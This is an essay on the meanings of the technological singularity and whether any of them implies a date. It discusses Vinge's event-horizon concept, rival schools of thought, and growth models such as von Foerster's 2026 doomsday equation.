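# Does the Technological Singularity Have to Be Near? Definitions, Dates and the Event Horizon

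## What "singularity" means and where a date could enter

The technological singularity is a proposed break in history caused by technology. Writers usually tie it to superhuman intelligence, meaning a mind, artificial or enhanced, that surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Others mean runaway growth in technology or the whole economy. Whether the term implies that the event is near depends on which of at least nine definitions is used. Readers can easily assume that it does, because the best-known proponents have mostly expected the singularity within decades (the inventor Ray Kurzweil has long named 2045).

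### A remark without a year

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is in an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped design early computers. He died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and the way people live were changing faster and faster. Ulam wrote that the trend seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

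The remark describes change that is speeding up and seems to lead somewhere. It contains no year, and Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) shows that the sentence was already in a draft Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, also without a year.

Von Neumann did make forecasts. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the course of the Second World War came true, but that after the war he wrongly thought an almost immediate calamity extremely likely. In a 1955 essay for *Fortune*, *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann expected a crisis brought on by technology to grow far beyond earlier patterns by 1980, but he wrote that nobody could say when or how it would end. That crisis concerned a planet running out of room for its political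 tensions, so the essay is weak evidence for what he had in mind when he talked to Ulam.

### Infinite formulas and black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula becomes infinite or has no value. For example, 1/x equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, but has no value when x is 0. When the variable is time, the singularity falls on a date. For instance, 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the year t approaches T. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity on a definite date, which exponential growth never does. The formula has a singularity whether T is 2050 or 9000, so only measurements can determine T.

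Near an "essential" singularity, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For instance, e^(1/x) grows to infinity as x falls towards 0 from above, but shrinks to 0 as x rises towards 0 from below. If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was describing something closer to lawlessness than to infinite growth. He may just as well have used it as a figure of speech, and we can't tell which from one sentence in a memoir.

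Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in space and time themselves. According to *Singularities and Black Holes* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009, revised 2025), a traveller whose path led into one would "run out of world" after a finite time on her own watch. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts a singularity at the centre of a typical black hole.

The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from within which no signal can escape. For a non-rotating black hole with the mass of the Sun, it lies about three kilometres from the centre. A traveller who crosses it will unavoidably reach the singularity later. People who write about technology use both images, which correspond to different moments.

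Someone crossing the horizon notices nothing special. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the crossing as the last moment at which a light signal from her could still escape. Observers at a safe distance never see her cross. Instead, her signals reach them at longer and longer intervals, and she seems to hover just above the horizon. Conditions at the horizon need not be violent. If all the stars of the Milky Way drifted together while keeping their distances in proportion, they would lie inside a common horizon long before any of them had to collide.

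Curiel (2018), in *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole*, calls the horizon "prescient" because its position today also depends on what somebody throws in tomorrow. "No escape" means no escape however long one tries, so locating the horizon requires knowledge of the entire future, which no local measurement can provide. According to *Black holes and black hole thermodynamics without event horizons* (2008), an event horizon could be passing through us right now if a large enough shell of matter were collapsing on us from far away.

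If history had a horizon in this strict sense, people could cross it without noticing, and nobody could prove the date of the crossing from evidence available on the day. Black-hole physics gives no reason to think history has one. The analogy can do little more than clarify what somebody is claiming.

### Nine meanings and three schools

Physicists do not agree on what a black hole is. Curiel asked colleagues in many fields for a definition, got conflicting answers, and concluded that the variety is mostly useful, as long as people are careful when they apply a result from one field in another. People discussing the technological singularity have often not been that careful. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg complained of an "unfortunately large number of meanings", which writers conflate because the events would probably, though not necessarily, happen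 in parallel. He listed nine meanings but did not sort them by date. The answers in the last column below follow from the wording of each definition.

| Meaning | What would happen | Does it contain a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | No; a growth rate and a chosen threshold would give one |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of still better tools | No |
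| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds design still smarter ones in a feedback loop | No; only an order of events |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than ours come into existence | No; any year would do |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee the future from present knowledge | No |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes on a new form of organisation | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings gains and instability, then a crisis | No |
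| Inflexion point | Progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Only that there is one, possibly in the past |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Only that there is one |

None of the definitions in the table includes a year, but two of them, infinite progress and the inflexion point, require that a date exist. This matters little for infinite progress, since few people, if any, find the idea plausible. Sandberg regrets that the word "singularity" has led critics to dismiss all the other meanings as unphysical too. D. J. LePoire fitted a curve with an inflexion point to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925, so by that definition the singularity in physics happened about a century ago.

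Sandberg saw three main groups among the nine: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described much the same three schools three years earlier, in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, holds that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives, while technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough for us to predict, with fair precision, when inventions such as artificial intelligence will arrive.

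The Event Horizon school follows the novelist Vernor Vinge. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will "shortly" improve on them, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart as that mind, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as Deep Blue.

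The Intelligence Explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky himself belongs to it. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and go far past the human level before reaching physical limits.

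The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the Event Horizon school, which holds that this period is unpredictable. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion school, which implies that progress would by then have outpaced the curve. These two schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because a rapid climb to the limits of physics is itself a prediction about the period that the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable.

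The schools also differ over what can be dated. If the strong claim of Accelerating Change holds, dates can be calculated both before and after superhuman minds arrive. The Event Horizon view allows a forecast of that arrival but of nothing beyond it. The idea of an intelligence explosion includes a pace but no starting date. The only word about nearness in all six claims is that "shortly", and the argument does not need it. A weaker player would have found Deep Blue's moves just as hard to guess if its engineers had built it in 2300.

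### Three ways for a date to get in

A date can be part of the definition of "singularity", so that the same event in another year would not count. It can also follow from a model fitted to measurements. Or someone can forecast it separately, using evidence that is independent of the definition.

We can easily test whether a definition of the singularity includes a date by imagining that machines surpass us in 2600 and everything else happens as described. If the event would still count as a singularity, the definition does not require it to be near. By this test, none of Sandberg's nine definitions includes a date.

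The "mindstep equation" of Gerald Hawkins, which Sandberg reports, is an example of a model that yields a date. It gives the years in which human thought takes a fundamental turn, with each gap between turns a quarter of the one before. The turns fall in 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045, and after that the gaps shrink so fast that infinitely many turns occur before 2054. Hawkins had only five data points, which is thin support for such an exact date. If the turns of 1543 and 1926 stay fixed but each gap is a third of the one before, the limit moves from 2054 to about 2117. Sandberg also warns more generally that recent events loom larger in memory, that it is easy to pick points that suit one's expectations, and that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try formulas that have one.

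Vinge (1993) made the best-known separate forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. After looking at the trend in computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *Singularity*, a reply to critics, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims, only the first of which involved timing. He wrote that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence, whenever it came, would make further progress harder to understand than any past advance.

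Hawkins's derived date and Vinge's separate forecast both draw on measurements, but a missed date would have different consequences for each. If the turns have not crowded together by 2054, Hawkins's formula is wrong. Vinge's point about understanding would be unaffected if 2030 ended without a superhuman mind, because that would only show that he had misjudged the hardware or what people would do with it.

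### Near is not the same as fast

Asking when the singularity will happen can mean asking for the trigger date, when superhuman intelligence (or the machine that starts the feedback loop) first exists, or for the transition length, the time from that date to the transformed world. Nearness depends on the trigger date and speed depends on the transition length, and neither determines the other. For example, the singularity would be fast but distant if the world changed beyond recognition within two years starting in 2600, and near but slow if the transformation started next year and took two centuries.

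In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) separated the two when he criticised Vinge. He read Vinge as claiming that superhuman AIs would appear within a few decades, and that within a few more years they would turn the world into something very hard to imagine. Hanson thought most people would accept changes on that scale over a billion years, and that Vinge's radical claim was that they would happen in a few years. He gave Vinge credit for allowing that the transition might be slower, but did not accept this as a substitute for an argument that it would be fast.

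Definitions of the singularity often do include speed, and this is probably where much of the confusion starts, since people easily hear "sudden" as "soon". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic of the idea, defines the hypothesis as the claim that artificial agents able to improve themselves will "quickly" surpass the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude. "Quickly" limits how long this growth takes once it begins, but not how long it takes to begin.

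A 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff has the same gap. He let machines join the community of computer scientists, so that a larger community improved computers faster and better computers enlarged the community. In Sandberg's worked figures, the model runs to infinity in under five years at a high rate of spending on AI, in about 11 years at a tenth of that rate, and in a little over 21 years at a hundredth. Those years are counted from when machines come close to human ability, which the equations would allow to happen in 2030 or in 2830.

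## The event-horizon definition: the point where prediction fails

On the event-horizon definition, the singularity is the point when minds smarter than ours take over, so nobody beforehand can predict what comes after. Vernor Vinge developed this definition over more than two decades. He was a mathematician as well as a novelist, and a professor at San Diego State University until 2000, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. But he came to the idea through a practical difficulty in writing stories.

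### From a rejected story to an opaque wall

One of Vinge's first published stories, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee linked to a computer. When he then tried to sell a story about a human with superhuman intelligence, the magazine editor John W. Campbell turned it down and told him that nobody, Vinge included, could write such a story. An author can portray a clever chimpanzee because he is smarter than it is, but Campbell meant that he cannot portray a mind far above his own.

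Vinge later applied Campbell's point to the future as a whole. His "first in-print fling at the Singularity", as he calls it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. He argued there that once we create minds greater than our own, the world will pass beyond our understanding, and he compared the change to the tangled space-time at the centre of a black hole.

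Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) dramatizes the argument. Its characters emerge from "bobbles", bubbles in which no time passes, to find the Earth empty, and they try to reconstruct the last years before everyone vanished. Innovations that used to take years had come in months and then in days, and then the record stops. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes the characters' description of what happened as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". They add that the new models are beyond human intelligence. Brand also reports that Vinge predicted, outside the story itself in an afterword of 1985, that a real singularity would happen within his readers' lifetimes.

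Vinge made the full argument in a 1993 essay, which he presented at a NASA symposium and then revised for *Whole Earth Review*. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), begins with four ways technology might produce minds above the human level. Computers might become that intelligent by themselves, large networks might do so together with their users, people might become so closely linked to machines that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain.

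However they arrive, such minds then take over the work of making progress. Progress speeds up, then speeds up again because part of the work is building even smarter minds. Vinge compared this with evolution. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run a "what if" in their heads instead of trying everything out in the world. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from our past as we are from the lower animals. Vinge concluded that we must discard our old models at that point.

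Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs perhaps a million times faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ from ours in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight. The claim that we can't predict what we can't think seems to depend on strong superhumanity. If only weak superhumanity arrived, events would move too fast for anyone to forecast them in time, but historians could still explain them afterwards with enough work.

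### The essence and the bet

"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote, to distinguish his view from that of von Neumann, who he thought had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. Later in the same essay he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence, so he wavered between defining the Singularity by the minds and by what they set off, but neither definition includes a date.

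The years come from his separate bet on 2005 to 2030, which rested on the trend in hardware. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. "Within thirty years" can slide forward for ever, but a bet that ends in 2030 can turn out wrong. (As of October 2026, it has a little over four years left.)

The bet also depended on the raw computing power of the brain, which nobody knew. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware was ten to forty years from matching it. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

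If, for illustration, computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes 15 years and a ten-billionfold increase takes about 50, so hardware would match the brain in 2007 or 2042. Vinge used the same definition of the singularity in both cases, but for the larger gap he thought hardware might instead stop improving before it matched the brain, and we might never see a singularity.

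Elsewhere in the essay he moved the event around in time without changing what it was. Science-fiction writers, he wrote, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies of superhuman beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable "soon". He also admitted, wryly, that he would be more comfortable regarding these events "from one thousand years' remove" instead of twenty. He may have been imagining himself looking back from long afterwards rather than ahead from long before, but the event is the same on either reading.

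Two interviews support the same reading. In 1995 he told *Wired*, in a passage that the Elon/Pew Predictions Database reproduces, that "if we ever succeed" in making machines as smart as humans, we would probably make smarter ones soon thereafter. "Soon" here means soon after the first success, whenever that happens. When Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, asked him about contact with extraterrestrials, he said that a "post-singularity" alien civilisation would be much less intelligible than an earlier one, a comparison that doesn't depend on when a singularity happens on Earth.

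Perhaps the most useful evidence that Vinge's concept includes no timetable comes from Robin Hanson, a critic who had looked hard for one. In a September 1998 email list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson tried to hold Vinge to specific claims about timing. Vinge replied with only his two claims about plausibility and understanding, and Hanson gave up. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but that "these opinions are not part of his concept of 'singularity'". Hanson meant this as a complaint, because it left him with too little to argue against.

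### The "fairly near future"

The best evidence for the opposite reading is a definition that Vinge (2007) gave at the start of *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk on long-term thinking. He called it plausible that people could use technology, "in the fairly near future", to create or become creatures that surpass us in every intellectual and creative respect. In the next sentence he called "this event" the "Technological Singularity" and compared our chance of imagining what lies beyond it to a flatworm's chance of imagining opera. He repeated the two sentences almost word for word in an interview with the magazine Reason.

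Vinge puts "in the fairly near future" in the first sentence, as part of what he finds plausible. The second sentence gives the name to "this event", the creation of the creatures. Nearness becomes part of the definition only if the two sentences are read as one. The flatworm comparison explains why we can't see past the event, and that explanation would still hold if the event happened in 2600.

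The rest of the talk is less consistent. Vinge described futures in which the Singularity doesn't happen, including a golden age lasting tens of thousands of years. He then considered what would follow, 20,000 or 50,000 years from now, and said that "even without the Singularity" the species would probably become something greater at some point. If superhumanity defines the Singularity and the date doesn't matter, it's hard to see why this wouldn't be a very late Singularity. Perhaps he was thinking of a gradual change with no sudden break.

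But he also joked about nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity is. He said that if it doesn't happen, planning beyond the next fifty years could be of great practical importance. Such planning would be just as important if the Singularity were due in 2300, so by "doesn't happen" he has to mean "doesn't happen soon".

So Vinge's wording leaves the date open, though his casual use of the word often doesn't, probably because he gave a general kind of event a capital letter and then spent years expecting one particular instance of it. In the same slides, he says that he still regards the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome "for our near future". He would not have needed those words if nearness were part of the meaning.

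### Who wrote "event horizon"

Vinge's 1993 essay never uses the phrase "event horizon" or mentions black holes. Its images are an opaque wall and an edge that we slide towards. The phrase appears in the magazine version, *Technological Singularity*, in a signed introduction by Stewart Brand, the issue's guest editor. Brand wondered whether we are approaching a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognisable.

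Six years later, Brand extended the comparison. He distinguished the event horizon from the singularity behind it, and credited Vinge with applying the singularity, as a metaphor, to human affairs. He wrote that people treat whatever may happen decades from now, "beyond the imagined event horizon", as unknowable, not merely unknown. He saw this as partly a habit, since he thought the mere prospect of a singularity already made people hurry and stop looking ahead, whether or not one was coming. He also placed the horizon roughly a few decades away, whereas the 1993 argument doesn't need a specific distance.

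Yudkowsky's 2007 label for Vinge's school probably helped the phrase "event horizon" stick, and later writers attribute it to Vinge himself. The essay *The Limits of Perception*, for example, credits him with likening the singularity to an event horizon. He may have done so in a talk or interview, but his black-hole comparison in *Omni* was to the centre, not the boundary, and anyone who cites the 1993 essay for "event horizon" is citing Brand.

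### A wall that stays put and a horizon that moves

Vinge places the wall at a specific event, the arrival of superhuman minds. If they arrive in 2600, the wall is 574 years away in 2026 and ten years away in 2590, and then people reach it. Foresight can also shrink because the world changes faster. A forecaster who can cope with only a certain amount of change can then predict fewer years ahead. This produces a moving horizon, which stays ahead of the observer and doesn't depend on superhuman minds.

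Vinge's writings contain both, and he didn't separate them. In the symposium version of the essay, which is online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he recalled that in the mid-1960s he could easily find ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age, though he saw the same effect in others. He also told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s it was easy to have ideas that didn't come true for 20 or 30 years. The symposium version compares the Singularity to a shock wave in a gas, which moves closer as we accelerate, unlike a wall that stands at a fixed event.

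A small calculation makes the difference visible. Its numbers are invented and it comes from none of these writers. Suppose people can foresee a fixed amount of change, C, measured in years of change at the pace of the year 2000. Let r be the pace of change, with r = 1 in 2000, and let it grow exponentially at a rate g. Over the next H years, the total change is then r(e^(gH) − 1)/g. People can see as far as the point where this total equals C, so

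H = ln(1 + gC/r) / g

Now let C be 50 and let the pace double every decade, which makes g about 0.069.

| Year of the observer | Pace r | Visible distance H | Last visible year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.001 | 118 years | 2018 |
| 1950 | 0.03 | 68 years | 2018 |
| 2000 | 1 | 21.6 years | 2022 |
| 2026 | 6.1 | 6.5 years | 2033 |
| 2045 | 22.6 | 2.1 years | 2047 |
| 2100 | 1,024 | 18 days | 2100 |

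The visible distance, H, falls from more than a century to a few weeks, but it never reaches zero because the number inside the logarithm is always greater than 1. If "prediction fails" meant only that H shrinks, the singularity would always be near and would never arrive.

The last column shows that observers in 1900 and 1950 can both see as far as 2018. As long as r is small, the last visible year hardly depends on when the observer is alive, and it settles at ln(gC)/g years after 2000. From far away, a moving horizon therefore looks like a fixed date, but people who live to see 2018 find that it has moved later. The date follows from how much change we assume people can foresee. With C = 500 instead of 50, it would be 2051.

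*The event horizon is near*, a short online note, uses an image to draw the same contrast. It suggests that Kurzweil's singularity is better described as an event horizon, because a horizon looks like a singularity to a distant observer but always appears to be further down to somebody falling in. The image fits the table fairly well, though the physics is loose, since the falling traveller does cross the horizon. In 1998, one of the commentators on Vinge's essay preferred the term "Concept Horizon" for the similar reason that it implies an observer and its position keeps receding.

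The weakest assumption here is that C stays fixed. People build better forecasting tools, and a research institute with good computer models may foresee more than any one person could in 1900. If C grew as fast as the pace of change, gC/r would stay constant and people would always see 21.6 years ahead. Establishing whether foresight has shrunk would take more evidence than the memories of a few novelists.

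This weakens one of Vinge's hints that the event is close. He took science-fiction writers' trouble seeing ahead as an early sign of superhuman intelligence. But a writer who can see six or seven years ahead can't tell whether a wall stands at 2035 or at 2600, because both dates are too far off to see. Faster change would have caused the same trouble even if nobody were ever going to build a superhuman mind.

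### Markets, weather and butterflies

The computer scientist Nick Szabo thought that the definition describes nothing special. He argued that if a singularity is a point past which we can't predict, then the stock market is a rolling singularity, and so are most aspects of the weather and many quantum events. Futurists have a terrible record of prediction, so he asked what was new about an unpredictable future.

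We can still predict a good deal about markets and weather. Nobody knows next year's share prices, but investors know roughly how shares behave over decades, including how often they crash. Climate scientists disagree about future warming, but only by a few degrees. Past Vinge's wall, we supposedly couldn't predict even the range of outcomes. We wouldn't know whether there would be any humans, or whether a single power would run everything.

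Szabo answered that ranges had failed before. Few people in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution, and few in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people can read. He is right that these were changes in kind, but much else stayed the same, and a forecaster in 1440 could safely have predicted another century of farmers, kings and taxes. The definition therefore withstands the objection only if "prediction fails" means that we can't predict even the broad outline, since forecasts normally miss the details.

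On the 1998 email list, Hal Finney argued that even if posthumans are to us as we are to insects, as a popular comparison has it, we might still draw simple and correct conclusions about them. Insects predict humans rather well on the level that matters to them. A butterfly flies away from large animals, and since humans are large and sometimes try to catch butterflies, its built-in model works. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people without understanding them.

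Finney didn't address what happens to a cockroach's model of humans when somebody invents an insecticide. The model works until then but can't be used to predict the invention, and the predictions that fail are the ones the cockroach's survival depends on.

Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and can reason about almost anything explained in enough detail, including kinds of minds that don't exist yet. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. On this view, there is one big step, from creatures that can't handle abstractions to creatures that can, and we have already taken it. There is no series of further levels, each incomprehensible from the one below. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we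 look, as it always has. He asked Vinge to disown the word "unknowable", which he thought had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point.

Other commentators that year looked for things we can already know about a world with superintelligence. One critic offered limits from physics and computer science. If relativity is right, no superintelligence will send signals faster than light. None will copy an unknown quantum state either, because physicists showed in 1982, from equations that had been around since the 1920s, that no device can. Computer scientists have also proved that certain problems have no efficient solution on any known kind of computer. These are real predictions, but not the ones most people want. The critic conceded that they were arguably not so interesting, and he was unsure whether we could say much about society or politics.

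A more ambitious proposal was to predict the future from the values of the people who build the first superintelligence. If the builders give it its goals and it keeps them, we can expect the world to move toward what the builders are likely to want. This relies on the strong assumption that they make no serious mistake in giving it those goals.

The same critic pointed out that if we could know nothing about life after the singularity, we would have no practical reason to bring it about in one way instead of another. Vinge plainly thought we could know something. In his 1993 essay, he compares the singularity to an avalanche and claims that we, who start it, have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Choosing initial conditions makes sense only if we have some idea of what they lead to. He also told the list that he enjoyed guessing about the world after the singularity, usually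 after admitting that he had no business doing so.

His wording moved back and forth accordingly. In 1995 he called things beyond the point "completely unknowable", in 1998 only "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and in 2007 as remote from us as opera is from a flatworm. The objections seriously weaken the first and third versions but barely affect the second, which is about how well we would understand the future and allows us to know some things about it.

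But the milder version makes the singularity harder to date. If our ability to predict declines gradually, there is no particular day on which it fails. We can only date the cause, the arrival of superhuman minds, and that requires a forecast of technology.

### Whether every era had one

If a singularity is any change that people fail to foresee, they have been passing through singularities for a very long time. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Singularity*, mentions the view that some kind of singularity has already happened, because earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted our world of phones and constant data. The printed book would have been similarly hard to predict for a scribe in 1440. By this standard, every era has a singularity a few decades ahead, so "the singularity is near" is true in every century and gives no information about ours in particular.

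Vinge would have to answer that those people could have understood the changes they failed to predict. The scribe didn't foresee mass literacy, but a visitor from the future could have explained it to him in an evening, whereas nobody can explain opera to a flatworm. In the interview with *Wired*, Vinge named only one past change as a close analogy, the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. On his account, there has been perhaps one such wall in the past, and the next would be the point at which minds appear whose ideas nobody could explain to us.

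The argument depends on whether such ideas exist, and Hanson disagreed with Vinge on this point. If Hanson is right that humans can grasp anything given enough time and explanation, then we will never reach a wall of the kind Vinge described, and superhuman minds would bring only a faster version of what the scribe went through. We have no example that could settle the question, because nobody has yet established that an idea is beyond all human understanding, and it isn't clear how anyone would.

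Even if the definition requires superhuman minds, much depends on what counts as one. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list in 1998, argued under the heading "been there, done that" that firms and markets already qualify. People say that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company builds them. He wrote that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the Singularity has already happened or is under way, as a product of language, money, writing and law. Vinge didn't dismiss the idea. He considered a gradual merging of people and machines into a sort of superorganism one plausible route to the Singularity, and he mentioned that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had told him this version took place centuries ago.

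## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Some writers have tried to date the singularity by fitting a curve to the history of population or of the world economy and extending it forwards. This method depends on whether a hyperbolic or an exponential curve describes the past better, because only a hyperbolic curve has a blow-up date, the year in which it becomes infinite.

### From a growth rate to a year

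Let x be whatever is growing, say the number of people, and suppose that

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

where k and a are constants. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g = k·x^a. If a is 0, the growth rate is always k. That is exponential growth. If a is greater than 0, the growth rate rises as x rises.

The quickest way to find the blow-up date is to follow 1/g, which is a length of time. At growth of 2% a year, 1/g is 50 years. Since x grows at the rate g, x^a grows at the rate a·g, and so does g itself. That means dg/dt = a·g², and it follows that 1/g falls by exactly a years with every year that passes. It reaches zero, and the growth rate becomes infinite, after

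1/(a·g) years

where g is today's growth rate. The table starts every curve at 2% in 2026.

| a | Years to blow-up | Blow-up date | Growth rate in 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2076 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2126 | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 3026 | 2.1% |
| 0 (exponential) | never | none | 2% |

With a = 1, x doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. With a = 0, every doubling takes about 35 years. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, note that x blows up in finite time for any positive value of a, however small.

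So a hyperbolic curve implies a date, but the date can be a thousand years away. A distant date is also very hard to detect. With a = 0.05, the first doubling takes 34.1 years, compared with 34.7 on the exponential curve. After one whole doubling, an observer would have to measure that 0.6-year difference to tell a curve that reaches infinity in 3026 from one that never does.

### Doomsday on a Friday

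The best-known date of this kind, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that a species that can communicate might grow faster as its numbers rise, whereas biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Members of such a species can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology and living conditions, and so faster growth. Their equation makes the growth rate rise with a power of the population.

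To test it, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed merely to copy one another. They then used least squares, the standard method of finding the curve with the smallest squared errors, to fit three numbers at once. The result was

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. In the notation used above, a is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The typical error was about 7%, which is impressive for a formula covering some hundred generations.

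The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day in the title is false precision, and surely a deliberate joke. The claim that the date was stable was meant more seriously. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper also runs the formula backwards, which works less well. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

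Historians disagree about how much of this von Foerster meant. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether von Foerster's paper was a warning, a satire of post-war fears about population or a mathematical parlour trick. He reports that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the paper against its critics with apparent seriousness, and never wrote about human population again. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster clearly didn't expect a doomsday in 2026. The end of von Foerster's paper supports Rocha, since it proposes a "peoplo-stat" to keep the population steady, which would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

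### When population left the curve

The middle column below comes from putting each year into the fitted formula.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | about 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | about 5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | about 7.8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion |

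For a long time, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes two pieces in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). On the predicted day, UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cited MacEachern as saying that the formula had for a while been more accurate than most demographers' forecasts, and that the population began to lag behind it around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has the population ahead in 1994, so it probably fell behind the formula in the mid-1990s.

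The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. Johansen and Sornette put its peak at 2.1% a year in 1970, while the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News also cites, puts the peak in the early 1960s. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99/τ, which was 1.5% in 1960 and 2.1% in 1980, and would have been 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. From 1980 on, it required faster growth than had ever occurred. The population stayed above the curve for more than a decade after that only because earlier growth had already put it there. Population totals therefore still seemed to confirm the theory in 1987, some twenty years after its central idea, that more people means faster growth, had failed.

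With a = 1 and the peak growth rate of g = 2.1% in 1970, the blow-up formula puts infinity 48 years away, in 2018, which is earlier than the paper's own date. The singularity looked nearest at about the time the growth pattern behind it ended. Cohen made a similar remark to *Popular Science*, that von Foerster's picture was right just when it stopped being right, as 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* reports in Slovene.

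Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why this growth pattern ended. Medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had driven the growth by keeping more children alive, not by leading people to have more. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, especially as they moved to cities and got access to contraception. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the birth rate is now slightly less than half that of 1960. The 1960 paper proposed almost exactly that cut, but it happened without the paper's "peoplo-stat", which was never built. The United Nations projection that Origo cites has the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then shrinking.

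Von Foerster's growth curve can't have been exponential, because an exponential curve is finite on every date, and his paper's title names the day his curve reaches infinity. UA.News and Origo both wrongly describe the growth as exponential.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

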